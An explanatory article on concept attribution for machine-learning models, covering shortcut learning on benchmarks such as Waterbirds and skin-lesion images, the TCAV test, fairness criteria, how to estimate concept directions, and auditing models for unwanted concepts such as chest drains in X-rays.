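# Using concept attribution to make machine-learning models more robust, fair and safe

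## Shortcuts, sensitive attributes and what concept attribution measures

Concept attribution methods measure how much a machine-learning model's output depends on a concept that people can name, such as the background of a photograph, a ruler beside a mole or the gender of a job applicant. Pixel-level explanations highlight regions of a single picture, and the viewer has to guess what those regions have in common. Concept attribution instead uses the values the model computes internally to calculate a score for the concept itself. Engineers use these scores to audit finished models and to train models to rely less on concepts they should not depend on.

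A bird classifier shows why this is useful. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) appeared over water, and 95% of the landbirds appeared over land. They then trained a standard image network, ResNet50, to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Its accuracy on new pictures was 97.3% when the results were weighted to match the training mix, but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background, where guessing would give 50%. The network relied heavily on the background. Its training results didn't reveal this, because it had classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land.

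### Why training does not settle the matter

A rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of those training pictures correctly. A large network can learn that rule and memorise the exceptions, which gives it the same perfect training accuracy as a network that learned to recognise the birds. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the exceptions. Every waterbird in their 2,066 training pictures is over water and every landbird is over land, so the labels can be predicted equally well from the bird or the background. After ordinary training on these pictures, DINOv2, a pretrained image network, scored 51.6% on its worst combination of bird and background.

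D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare this to a system with more unknowns than equations, such as x + y = 10, which has infinitely many solutions. Holding back a test set does not help if the test pictures come from the same source, because the background rule works there too. In their experiments, changing an arbitrary choice such as the random seed did not change test accuracy, but it did change how the models behaved under harder tests.

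They separate this from cases where the shortcut does improve accuracy on the training distribution. Surgeons draw ink marks around skin lesions that worry them, and they may know things that the photograph does not show. The most accurate model on such data has to use the ink. It will fail in a clinic where it is used before anyone has marked the lesion.

When several rules fit the training data, neural networks tend to learn the simple one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes this as a bias towards cues that are easy to fit, such as textures, colour casts and watermarks. Its survey of known cases includes a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and a pneumonia detector that relied on markers specific to each hospital.

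All of these are spurious concepts, or shortcuts, which predict the label in the training data but are not a sound reason for the answer. A sensitive concept is a personal characteristic, such as race or gender, that a decision should not depend on. The objection to using one is that it is unfair, and often that it is illegal. Even if gender predicts an employer's past hiring decisions very well, and would predict next year's too, the employer should not use it. Measuring accuracy cannot show which attributes are sensitive. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) assumes that people have chosen the protected attributes before the mathematical analysis begins.

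### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa and colleagues divide the data into groups, one for each combination of class and concept. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among these groups. The counts below are invented, but they have the same 95-to-5 skew as the training pictures.

| Group | Test photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 466 | 98.1% |
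| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 10 | 40.0% |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 14 | 56.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 960 | 96.0% |

Average accuracy is 96%, but worst-group accuracy is 40%. Twenty-six of the forty errors are on the fifty photographs where the bird and background do not match. These photographs are too rare to lower the average much. If the four groups were the same size, average accuracy would be about 73%.

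Worst-group accuracy also has weaknesses. In a group of 25, one photograph changes the result by four percentage points. The measure also requires a background label for every picture, and Delzer and Bender point out that such labels are seldom available outside benchmarks. In the applications they have in mind, especially medical ones, the rare groups may contain too few cases to choose between models reliably.

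The bird pictures are now a standard benchmark called Waterbirds, with 4,795 training images. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is used similarly. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the concept of gender should not affect the answer. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, and a standard network trained by Sagawa and colleagues reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group.

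The medical counterpart comes from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which publishes close-up photographs of skin lesions. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, went through the 25,331 images of its 2019 challenge and found 9,187 with dark rims from the lens, 3,445 with rulers and 621 with ink marks. Such an artifact can appear in only one class. In the 20,394 ISIC images used for *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), 8,349 of the 17,881 benign cases have a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the 2,513 malignant cases does. The researchers had to paste patches into malignant images to test on that combination. Rulers are less strongly tied to the diagnosis. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) gives a rough count of 13% of cancerous images with some sort of measure in view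 against 5% of benign ones, since doctors like to show the size of a lesion they have diagnosed as cancer. The networks in that study still exploited the difference.

### The TCAV test, step by step

Worst-group accuracy requires pictures from every group, and it shows a failure but not what inside the model causes it. Describing what happens inside the model requires two more terms, activation and concept direction. The activation at a layer is the list of numbers that the network computes there for a given input. If the list has 384 numbers, each photograph corresponds to a point in a 384-dimensional space. A concept direction is a direction in that space that represents a concept. As a point moves along it, the activation becomes more like those of pictures that contain the concept.

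Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) built a test on this idea in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* and called it Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). For example, an analyst might want to know whether a network's "waterbird" score depends on water in the background. In this simplified example, the chosen layer outputs only two numbers, a₁ and a₂.

The analyst first collects a set of pictures of water and a set of random pictures. These need not come from the network's training data. For one concept, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from an image search.

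Next comes the direction. The analyst passes both sets through the network, records the activations and fits a linear classifier that separates them. Say the boundary comes out as 4a₁ + 3a₂ = 10, with most water pictures above it. The arrow at right angles to that line is (4, 3). Dividing by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6), the concept activation vector. (Other ways of fitting a direction exist, and they can give different answers.)

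The analyst then asks how the class score would respond to a small step along v. Write f(x) for the activation of photograph x, and h for the readout, the part of the network above the layer, which turns activations into the waterbird score. The directional derivative is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each of the two numbers, and the dot product combines those rates in the proportions that v sets. Because the readout is not linear, the gradient differs from photograph to photograph. Five invented waterbird photographs might give this:

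| Photograph | Gradient ∇h | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 1) | 0.2 |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | −0.2 |
| 5 | (1.5, 0) | 1.2 |

For the first one, the sum is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2, so a step of 0.1 towards "water" raises the waterbird score by about 0.22.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S is positive:

TCAV = (number of waterbird photographs with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of waterbird photographs)

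Here that is 4 out of 5, or 0.8.

The score of 0.8 means very little on its own, because even two sets of random pictures will yield some direction. Suppose they give (0.6, −0.8). The five derivatives are then 0.4, 1.0, −1.1, 1.1 and 0.9, and the score is again 0.8. The opposite direction is just as likely and would score 0.2, so over many tries meaningless directions average 0.5. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the concept direction many times, typically 500, each time against a fresh batch of random pictures, and run a t-test on whether the scores differ from 0.5. Five refits that scored 0.8, 0.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.8 would pass, because their mean is nearly five standard errors above 0.5. But the refits all use the same water pictures, so the test does not guard against a badly chosen concept set, such as one where every water picture also contains a gull and the direction is therefore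 partly about gulls.

The score also discards the size of each derivative, so photograph 3, with a derivative of 0.2, counts as much as photograph 1, with 2.2. A concept with a tiny but consistent influence can score 1.0. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that keeps the magnitudes, and methods that train against a concept do keep them.

The test confirmed some expected associations in two widely used image classifiers, such as stripes mattering for "zebra". It also found the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither network had gender among its labels. To check whether such scores can be trusted, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network could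 stay accurate only if it had learned to use the picture. All four networks had used the picture for cabs, while for cucumbers it depended on how often the captions had been wrong. The TCAV scores closely matched both patterns. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps (heat maps of important pixels) from these networks identified the more important concept 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The experiment is good evidence that TCAV can work, but it was small, and its two concepts, the caption and the pictured object, are easy to separate.

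### Encoding, reliance and expression

A model can encode information without using it. For example, a résumé screener might turn each résumé into an activation and then into a score. The model encodes gender if somebody can recover the applicant's gender from the activation, and it relies on gender if changing the gender and nothing else changes the score. Encoding gender affects who gets an interview only if the model also relies on it.

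A model can encode gender without using it. Suppose its activations are two numbers, the first for gender (+1 or −1) and the second for experience. Two applicants who differ only in gender have activations (+1, 3) and (−1, 3). A readout with weights (0, 2) gives both a score of 6, while one with weights (0.5, 2) gives them 6.5 and 5.5. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from activations, would recover gender perfectly in both cases because the activations are the same for both readouts. The derivative of the score along the gender direction (1, 0) is 0 for the first readout and 0.5 for the second. Fel and colleagues prove that, for a linear readout, this derivative and several related measures are zero exactly when the readout puts no weight on the direction.

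Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed how easily models encode information they don't use. They trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one model's activations with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% when the same model was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Guessing gives 50%. Much of that accuracy came from the pretrained word representations the models started with. When they started one model from random values instead, probe accuracy fell from 84% to 60%, which is still above chance. Finding gender inside a screener with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the screener discriminates.

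Expression, which is also distinct, refers to whether a concept appears in the model's output or, when researchers look inside the model, how strongly it appears in the activations. A model that writes a paragraph about each applicant expresses gender when it writes "she", whether or not its recommendation depends on gender. Fel and colleagues give an example in which a model should rely on a concept without expressing it. To refuse a harmful request, a language model has to rely on recognising the harm, but its reply should contain nothing harmful. Expression and reliance also have to be measured differently. People can judge what an output expresses by reading it. They can also see that a résumé mentions gender, but they can't tell from reading it whether the score depended on gender.

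D'Amour and colleagues describe a direct test, which they call a contrastive evaluation, that changes one thing in the input and checks whether the output changes. This is easy for a bird on a pasted background but harder for a résumé, because gender may show in a first name, a sports club and a gap in employment, and an edit that misses one of them leaves evidence of gender in place. Concept attribution makes the change in activation space instead, so its result is only as reliable as the direction used to represent the concept.

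### Three meanings of "fair"

Researchers have defined fairness towards groups or individuals using several formal criteria that conflict with each other. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified.

Equal selection rates, or demographic parity, asks that the same share of men and women get through. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes it as a stricter form of the American "four-fifths rule", under which the selection rate of any race, sex or ethnic group must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Equal error rates, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines under the name equalized odds, asks that qualified men and qualified women get through equally often, and likewise unqualified men and unqualified women. A flawless screener would select the 50 men and the 30 women. Its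 error rates are equal, at zero. Its selection rates are 50% and 30%, a ratio of 0.6, and it fails even the four-fifths rule. Selecting 40 of each would repair that, and would mean turning away ten qualified men and accepting ten unqualified women. (All this assumes that the record of who is "qualified" can itself be trusted. If it reflects old prejudice, equal error rates will preserve the prejudice.)

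The remaining criterion applies to individuals and requires that the decision stay the same when only the attribute changes. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant, who should get the same answer if only their race or gender were different. A reliance measure gives information about this criterion but not about the other two. For example, the flawless screener may put no weight on gender and still select 50 men and 30 women.

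Even here the match is imperfect, because "only the attribute changes" can mean that everything else stays fixed or that whatever the attribute causes changes too. Kusner and colleagues' definition, counterfactual fairness, uses the second meaning. In their example, an insurer cannot observe aggressive driving but can observe who drives a red car. Aggressive drivers like red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The taste for red can be written as U + A, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for members of that race and 0 for everyone else. An insurer that prices on colour alone never looks at race, but it charges those members more for the same driving. An insurer that prices on colour minus A recovers U exactly and charges only for driving. If race changes while colour stays fixed, the first insurer's price stays the same and the second's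 changes. A test of direct reliance on race would therefore clear the unfair insurer and flag the fair one, so an auditor also has to measure reliance on proxies such as colour.

Researchers also dispute whether this wider definition is a separate criterion. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm that satisfies the definition also has equal selection rates, and that any algorithm with equal selection rates can be trivially modified to satisfy it. Silva, who helped write the original definition, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that for any predictor with equal selection rates, there is a causal account that fits the same data but in which the predictor treats individuals unfairly. Silva's point matters more to an auditor, because an employer can calculate selection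 rates from a spreadsheet of past decisions, but checking counterfactual fairness requires someone to commit to a causal account of how gender shapes a résumé.

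## Estimating the direction that stands for a concept

The TCAV test takes its concept direction from a linear probe, which is trained to detect the concept. But measuring how much a model relies on the concept requires the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, and the two directions can be very different.

### Detecting a concept and changing it

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers. The first, z₁, is the concept plus some noise, and the second, z₂, is the same noise alone. "Noise" here means anything else that varies between inputs, such as the brightness of a photograph. Switching the concept on adds 1 to z₁ and leaves z₂ as it was, so the concept moves activations along (1, 0). Four invented inputs look like this:

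| Concept | Noise | z₁ | z₂ | z₁ − z₂ | z₁ + z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| off | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| on | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| on | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The ideal detector is z₁ − z₂, with weights (1, −1), because the subtraction cancels the noise. Using z₁ alone works less well because its values are −2 and 2 without the concept and −1 and 3 with it, so any cut-off misclassifies at least one input.

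Suppose the readout is z₁ + z₂. The score rises by 1 whenever the concept switches on, from −4 to −3 or from 4 to 5. But the gradient is (1, 1), so the derivative along the detector (1, −1) is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. An analyst who used the probe's weights as the concept direction would wrongly conclude that the score does not depend on the concept. A readout that uses only z₂ never responds to the concept, but its derivative along the detector is −1, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that it does. Along (1, 0), the derivative is 1 for the first readout and 0 for the second, which is correct in both cases.

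Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) described this problem in brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their version of the example, one channel records a brain signal mixed with a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the disturbance. The best classifier gives both channels equally large weights, although the second contains no brain signal. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and leave the tissue that needed removing.

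They explain that a detector has to both amplify the signal and suppress everything else, and a single weight can serve either purpose. In another of their examples, only one of two channels differs between two experimental conditions. That channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition. The best combination of the two reaches 0.92, and it puts twice as much weight on the channel that does not differ. They call a model that computes the signal from the data a backward model, and one that describes how the signal appears in the data a forward model. A probe is a backward model. Reliance is about what happens when the concept changes, so measuring it requires a forward model.

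### How to calculate the directions

Let t be 1 for an input with the concept and 0 for one without it. Let z̄ and t̄ be the averages of z and t, and let C be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Researchers commonly use one of these three vectors:

- Probe (fitted by least squares): w = C⁻¹ Cov(z, t)
- Difference of means: d = (average z with the concept) − (average z without it)
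- Signal vector: s = the sum over all inputs of (z − z̄)(t − t̄)

In the example, z₁ has a variance of 4.25, z₂ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. Cov(z, t) is (0.25, 0). Multiplying it by C⁻¹ gives w = (1, −1), while d and s are both (1, 0).

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) prove in *Navigating Neural Space* that the signal vector and the difference of means point in the same direction whenever the labels are yes or no. The signal formula also accepts graded labels, such as the share of a picture that is water. The probe's weights are proportional to C⁻¹d. The factor C⁻¹ turns the probe away from directions in which activations vary for other reasons, which improves detection but also moves the weights away from d. The weights and d are certain to point in the same direction only if activations vary equally in every direction.

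Haufe and colleagues also show that multiplying a detector's weights by C converts them into a direction of change. Here that gives (4.25 − 4, 4 − 4) = (0.25, 0), which again points along (1, 0). An analyst who has only a probe can therefore recover a usable direction, provided the probe is sound.

Probes are also sensitive to the units of the activations. If z₁ is a thousand times larger, the concept moves activations a thousand times further along it, but the weight on z₁ in a logistic-regression probe shrinks to a thousandth. The weights become (0.001, −1), which is almost entirely along z₂, even though z₂ does not respond to the concept. Rescaling the activations first reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that people often skip this step. Probes also depend on two settings that the difference of means does not have, the random seed and the regularisation strength (which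 keeps the weights small). Pahde and colleagues found that probes change with both, particularly when there are few examples.

The same distinction applies to sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The encoder computes how active each feature is, so its weights can be used to detect a concept. The decoder turns features back into activations, so its weights give the direction in which each feature changes the activations. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend using the encoder's weights to detect a concept and the decoder's to correct a model.

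### Testing a direction against a known change

When researchers can add a concept to an image, they can observe which way the activations move. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024), in *From Hope to Safety*, did this with three artifacts. They hid a text message in the least significant bits of skin-lesion images, increased the brightness of hand X-rays, and stamped a time on ordinary photographs. They passed each image through the network VGG-16 with and without the artifact and subtracted one activation from the other. Alignment is the cosine similarity between this shift and the estimated concept direction. It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the two-number example, the difference of means has an alignment of 1, and the probe's weights have about 0.71.

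Signal vectors had an alignment of over 0.9 with the average shift. Directions from support vector machines (classifiers that separate two groups by the widest possible gap) and from ridge, lasso and logistic regression had alignments below 0.6. Every method aligned less well with the shifts in individual images, though signal vectors often scored twice as high as the others. Some images barely changed when the artifact was added, for example when a black timestamp was placed on a dark background.

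This test somewhat favours the signal vector, because the average shift is also a difference of means, taken over matched images. But a reliance measure is supposed to follow this shift, so a direction that scores badly here is a poor choice for measuring reliance. For these three artifacts, Dreyer and colleagues drew heatmaps of the image regions associated with each direction. The badly aligned directions highlighted the artifacts about as well as the signal vectors did, so a visual check would have missed the problem.

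Pahde and colleagues repeated the comparison at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, using three datasets. The signal vector was better aligned at every layer, but the support vector machine better separated images with the concept from images without it. Haufe and colleagues' argument predicts this trade-off.

### Effects on audits and corrections

A misaligned direction can change the result of an audit. Pahde and colleagues generated images of birds in ten classes. Each class was defined by a single part, such as the beak or the wings, and the other parts were chosen at random. A network can classify these birds only by using the defining parts, so the TCAV score for such a part should be far from 0.5, the value that means no influence. For VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, signal vectors gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while probes gave scores closer to 0.5 and so understated the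 networks' dependence on these parts. For ResNet-18, every method gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible.

The method used to estimate the direction also affects attempts to correct a model. Fel and colleagues trained readouts on a frozen DINOv2 network, using only the Waterbirds pictures in which bird and background match. They added a reliance penalty, a training term that discourages dependence on the chosen direction. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% when the penalty used the difference of means and about 80% when it used a logistic probe fitted on the same examples. The gap was similar for linear and nonlinear readouts. Accuracy also fell as they moved the direction away from the difference of means. They report more than 94% in other tests with the frozen network, so the ten-point gap is more informative than either figure alone.

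They suggest that a probe can choose a direction in which activations hardly vary, so that a penalty along it leaves most of the background information free for the readout to use. To test this, they searched for the unit direction v that maximises

R²(v) × V(v)^γ

where R² is the squared correlation between the concept and the activations' position along v, V is the variance of the activations along v, and γ sets how much variance counts. Setting γ to 0 gives the least-squares probe, and setting it to 1 gives the difference of means. Very large values give the direction of greatest variance, whatever the concept. In the two-number example, the probe's direction has a perfect R² of 1 but a variance of only 0.125. The difference of means has an R² of about 0.06 and a variance of 4.25, so its product is twice as large.

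On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy at γ = 0 was about 61% for the linear readout and 63% for the nonlinear one. As γ increased, accuracy rose quickly, levelled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and then fell when variance dominated. The nonlinear readout did about 1.5 points better near γ = 1.5 than at γ = 1. The difference of means is therefore one of several directions that work about equally well, and it needs no search.

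The results from Pahde and colleagues are more mixed. They trained networks on skin-lesion images in which 1% of the melanomas carried a timestamp, corrected the networks with a reliance penalty, and then tested them with the timestamp on every image. ResNet-18's accuracy in this test was 54% before correction, at most 60% after correction with a probe, and 73% after correction with the signal vector. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76% with the signal vector but stayed at 82% or higher with every probe. For hand X-rays with altered brightness, a logistic probe did better than the signal vector (74% against 67%). Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals in the X-rays may be correlated with the artifact direction. Good alignment helps in most of these tests, but it does not ensure that a correction leaves the rest of the model's behavior unchanged.

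Probes are still better for deciding whether a concept is present. Pahde and colleagues recommend them for models that first score each input on a list of concepts and then classify it from those scores.

### Contaminated directions

All these formulas assume that examples with and without the concept are otherwise alike on average, which is usually false in the data that need correcting. Suppose a water background contributes (1, 0) to the activation and a waterbird contributes (0, 1). Suppose also that there are equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, with 95% of waterbirds pictured over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The average activation is then (1, 0.95) for water pictures and (0, 0.05) for land pictures. The difference of means is (1, 0.9), which represents the bird almost as strongly as the water.

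Correcting a model along this direction could make it worse. A readout with weights (0, 1) correctly uses only the bird, but its derivative along (1, 0.9) is 0.9, so a reliance penalty would push the model away from it. A readout with weights (−0.9, 1) has a derivative of zero and incurs no penalty, although it still uses the background, with water lowering its waterbird score by 0.9.

A probe would do better in this simple example because z₁ identifies the water perfectly, but with realistic noise the probe could no longer ignore the bird. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* with photographs in which cows usually stand on grass. A classifier that has to detect grass can improve its guesses by looking for horns, so its weights include some of the evidence for "cow". Citing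 Kumar and colleagues (2022), they explain that removing the background direction therefore also removes information about the animal, and removes more of it as the correlation gets stronger.

One remedy is to take all the examples from a single class. In the ISIC data, an analyst can compare benign images with and without a coloured patch, so the diagnosis cannot affect the difference. Balancing the classes on both sides of the comparison has a similar effect, and Fel and colleagues did this for chest X-rays by using equal numbers of patients with and without the disease in each group. But comparing within a class requires examples of that class both with and without the concept, which the training set in their version of Waterbirds does not contain. The two groups can also still differ in ways other than the concept.

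Paired images avoid this problem. Fel and colleagues placed each of 64 birds on a land background and a water background, subtracted the land activation from the water activation for each bird, and averaged the differences. The bird is the same in each pair, so its contribution largely cancels. The method needs no class labels, but someone has to change the concept without changing anything else, which is hard for a concept such as gender.

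Holstege and colleagues' remedy works with the correlated data as they are, provided each example has a label for both the concept and the task. They fit two logistic regressions together, one for the background and one for the animal, and require their weight vectors to be at right angles. Because either concept may take up several dimensions, they then repeat the process:

1. Fit the two vectors. If the animal vector passes the tests below, remove that direction from the activations and fit both vectors again.
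2. When no animal direction remains, the current background vector should be free of animal information. Keep it if it passes the tests, remove it from the original activations and start again from step 1.
3. Stop when no further background direction passes.

A background direction must pass two tests: it must predict the background better than always guessing the most common background, and better than it predicts the animal. The same tests apply to animal directions, with the roles swapped. Earlier methods did not compare the two concepts, so they could remove a direction that mainly represented the animal.

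On Waterbirds and CelebA, this method kept worst-group accuracy higher than the other concept-removal methods Holstege and colleagues tried, especially when the correlation was strong. On text, it was no better than the best of those methods. The text task was to spot contradictions between two sentences, and the spurious concept was a pair of exclamation marks at the end of the second. Holstege and colleagues suspect that the language model BERT had mixed the two concepts together during training.

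Joint estimation did better in a separate check on the same text data, which used a BERT model trained only on pairs without the exclamation marks. Because the marks could not help this model during training, removing the concept should not have affected its accuracy. Joint estimation did not reduce accuracy, while the other methods reduced it more as the correlation in the data used to find the direction increased.

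This method assumes that the directions for the two concepts are at right angles, which may not be true in a given network. If the background and the animal are perfectly correlated, their labels are identical, so no calculation can tell which direction belongs to which. The vectors are also still classifier weights, so the direction that best detects a concept may differ from the one that changes it. Paired images are safer when they are available, because they deal with both the correlation and this difference.

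### Which layer, and how many dimensions

An analyst also has to choose where in the network to measure. Pahde and colleagues note that simple concepts such as colours and edges appear in early layers, while more abstract ones, such as the patches in skin-lesion images, appear closer to the output. They corrected VGG-16 for the timestamp and the brightness change after its 11th convolutional layer, and for the patches after its 12th.

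Another advantage of later layers is that the readout from the last layer is often linear, so its derivative is the same for every input and gives the exact effect of a change of any size. At earlier layers, the derivative describes only small changes around one activation. When Fel and colleagues trained all of DINOv2 with their penalties, worst-group accuracy was 93% to 97.7% with the penalty at the last layer and 85.9% to 93.8% with it at block 9, an intermediate layer. Training the whole model can also change the layers below the penalty, which can make the original direction out of date. Dreyer and colleagues prevented this by freezing every layer up to the one where they measured the direction.

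Some concepts need more than one direction. A chest drain, for example, is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and it can appear on either side of an X-ray. Suppose a drain on the left moves activations by (1, 1) and one on the right moves them by (1, −1). If the two are equally common, the difference of means is (1, 0). A readout with weights (0, 1) has a derivative of zero along that direction, even though a left drain raises its score by 1 and a right drain lowers it by 1.

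Fel and colleagues dealt with this by pairing X-rays with and without a drain and recording the difference in activation for each pair. They took the average difference as the first dimension, added the directions in which the individual differences varied most around that average, and applied the penalty to all of these dimensions together. Eight dimensions worked better than one, but the test set had only 25 patients in each group, too few for a precise comparison. They also can't tell whether the extra dimensions captured different positions of the drain or other cues that accompany it, such as image borders and the leads of heart monitors. Each added dimension prevents the readout from using one more direction, so some of the evidence for the disease may be lost as well.

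## Auditing a trained model for unwanted concepts

An auditor who suspects a particular shortcut can test for it directly. Otherwise, the auditor has to search for concepts that affect the model's output and then decide which of them the model should not rely on. Direct tests are fairly reliable, but there is much less evidence that the searches work.

### Testing for a concept that someone has named

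If an auditor can add the concept to an input, the simplest test is the contrastive evaluation described earlier. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measure the result with a spurious score. They take inputs that lack the concept and that the model does not assign to a given class, add the concept, and calculate the share that the model now assigns to that class. For example, if pasting a hospital tag onto 200 X-rays of adult hands makes a model classify 180 of them as "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues treated a model as relying on the concept if it scored above 0.85, and as free of it if it scored below 0.1.

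Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used the same kind of edit to test the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset. Removing the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting one onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the predictions of a neural network trained for the same task.

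TCAV does not need edited inputs. Adebayo and colleagues advise its users to test the concept against the class it is supposed to predict. For example, a tag that appears only on children's X-rays may have no visible effect on the score for another age group.

### Clustering attribution maps

Researchers noticed the horse tags by looking at heatmaps for individual pictures. The dataset has 9,963 pictures, far more than anyone would want to inspect this way, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a partly automatic method called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It groups pictures by which regions affected the classifier's decision:

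1. Calculate a heatmap for every picture in a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each neuron in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its activation, they receive 6 and 2. At the end, the relevances of all the pixels add up to the class score.
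2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which makes them faster to compare.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering. This method treats the heatmaps as a network in which similar ones have strong links, and looks for parts of the network with few links between them.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to decide how many groups there are. Each well-separated group contributes a value near zero. The values 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.45, for example, suggest four groups, because there is a large jump after the fourth.
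5. Look at the heatmaps in each group and work out what they have in common.

SpRAy found four groups among the horse pictures. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the remaining two, they highlighted the copyright tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

The method also found a shortcut in the neural network that had seemed sound. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. Aeroplane pictures usually have plain blue sky at their borders, and the network had learned to recognise the padding this produced. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut. When they padded the pictures differently, the network's output changed strongly.

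Later papers have adapted the procedure. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) plots the intermediate coordinates from spectral clustering so that an analyst can see groups in larger datasets. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans and clusters the scans as well as the heatmaps.

A heatmap shows where the evidence is, so SpRAy is better suited to shortcuts that occupy a fixed place, such as a tag in the corner, than to those without a specific location, such as a colour cast over the whole picture. It can also miss rare cases, because a handful of unusual heatmaps may not form a separate group. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and severe imbalance between groups, which limits its use for labelling data before a correction.

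### Searching for a chest drain without naming it

An auditor can use the features of a sparse autoencoder as a ready-made list of candidate concepts. There may be thousands of them, but a language model that can read images can review them. Fel and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a dataset of 224,316 images from 65,240 patients.

Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to detect pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung. A classifier that detects chest drains instead will recognise patients who have already been treated and may miss those who still need treatment. The team selected 1,152 training images, one per patient. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly. They used a frozen medical-imaging network, RAD-DINO, to turn each image into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear readout on them.

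They searched for shortcuts in three steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on RAD-DINO's output, which gave 12,288 features.
2. They kept the 120 features whose peak activation was most strongly associated with the diagnosis in the training images.
3. For each of these features, they gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the five training images on which the feature was most active, with the active regions highlighted. The model described the highlighted structure and scored it from 0 to 10.

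The shortcut and the disease are perfectly correlated in such data, so the association in step 2 cannot separate them. Telling them apart requires medical knowledge, which the language model has to supply in step 3.

Fel and colleagues tried two prompts. In the first, which tests for a named concept, they told the language model that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a drain, and asked whether each feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. With this prompt, 24 features scored at least 8. In the second, they asked only whether each feature marked something that was not itself evidence of pneumothorax. They didn't mention drains, but they listed medical devices, image borders and printed text as examples of what might count. With this prompt, 38 features scored at least 8, including 18 of the 24 from the first prompt. The 38 features marked drains, heart monitor leads,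 text printed on the image and black strips at its edge.

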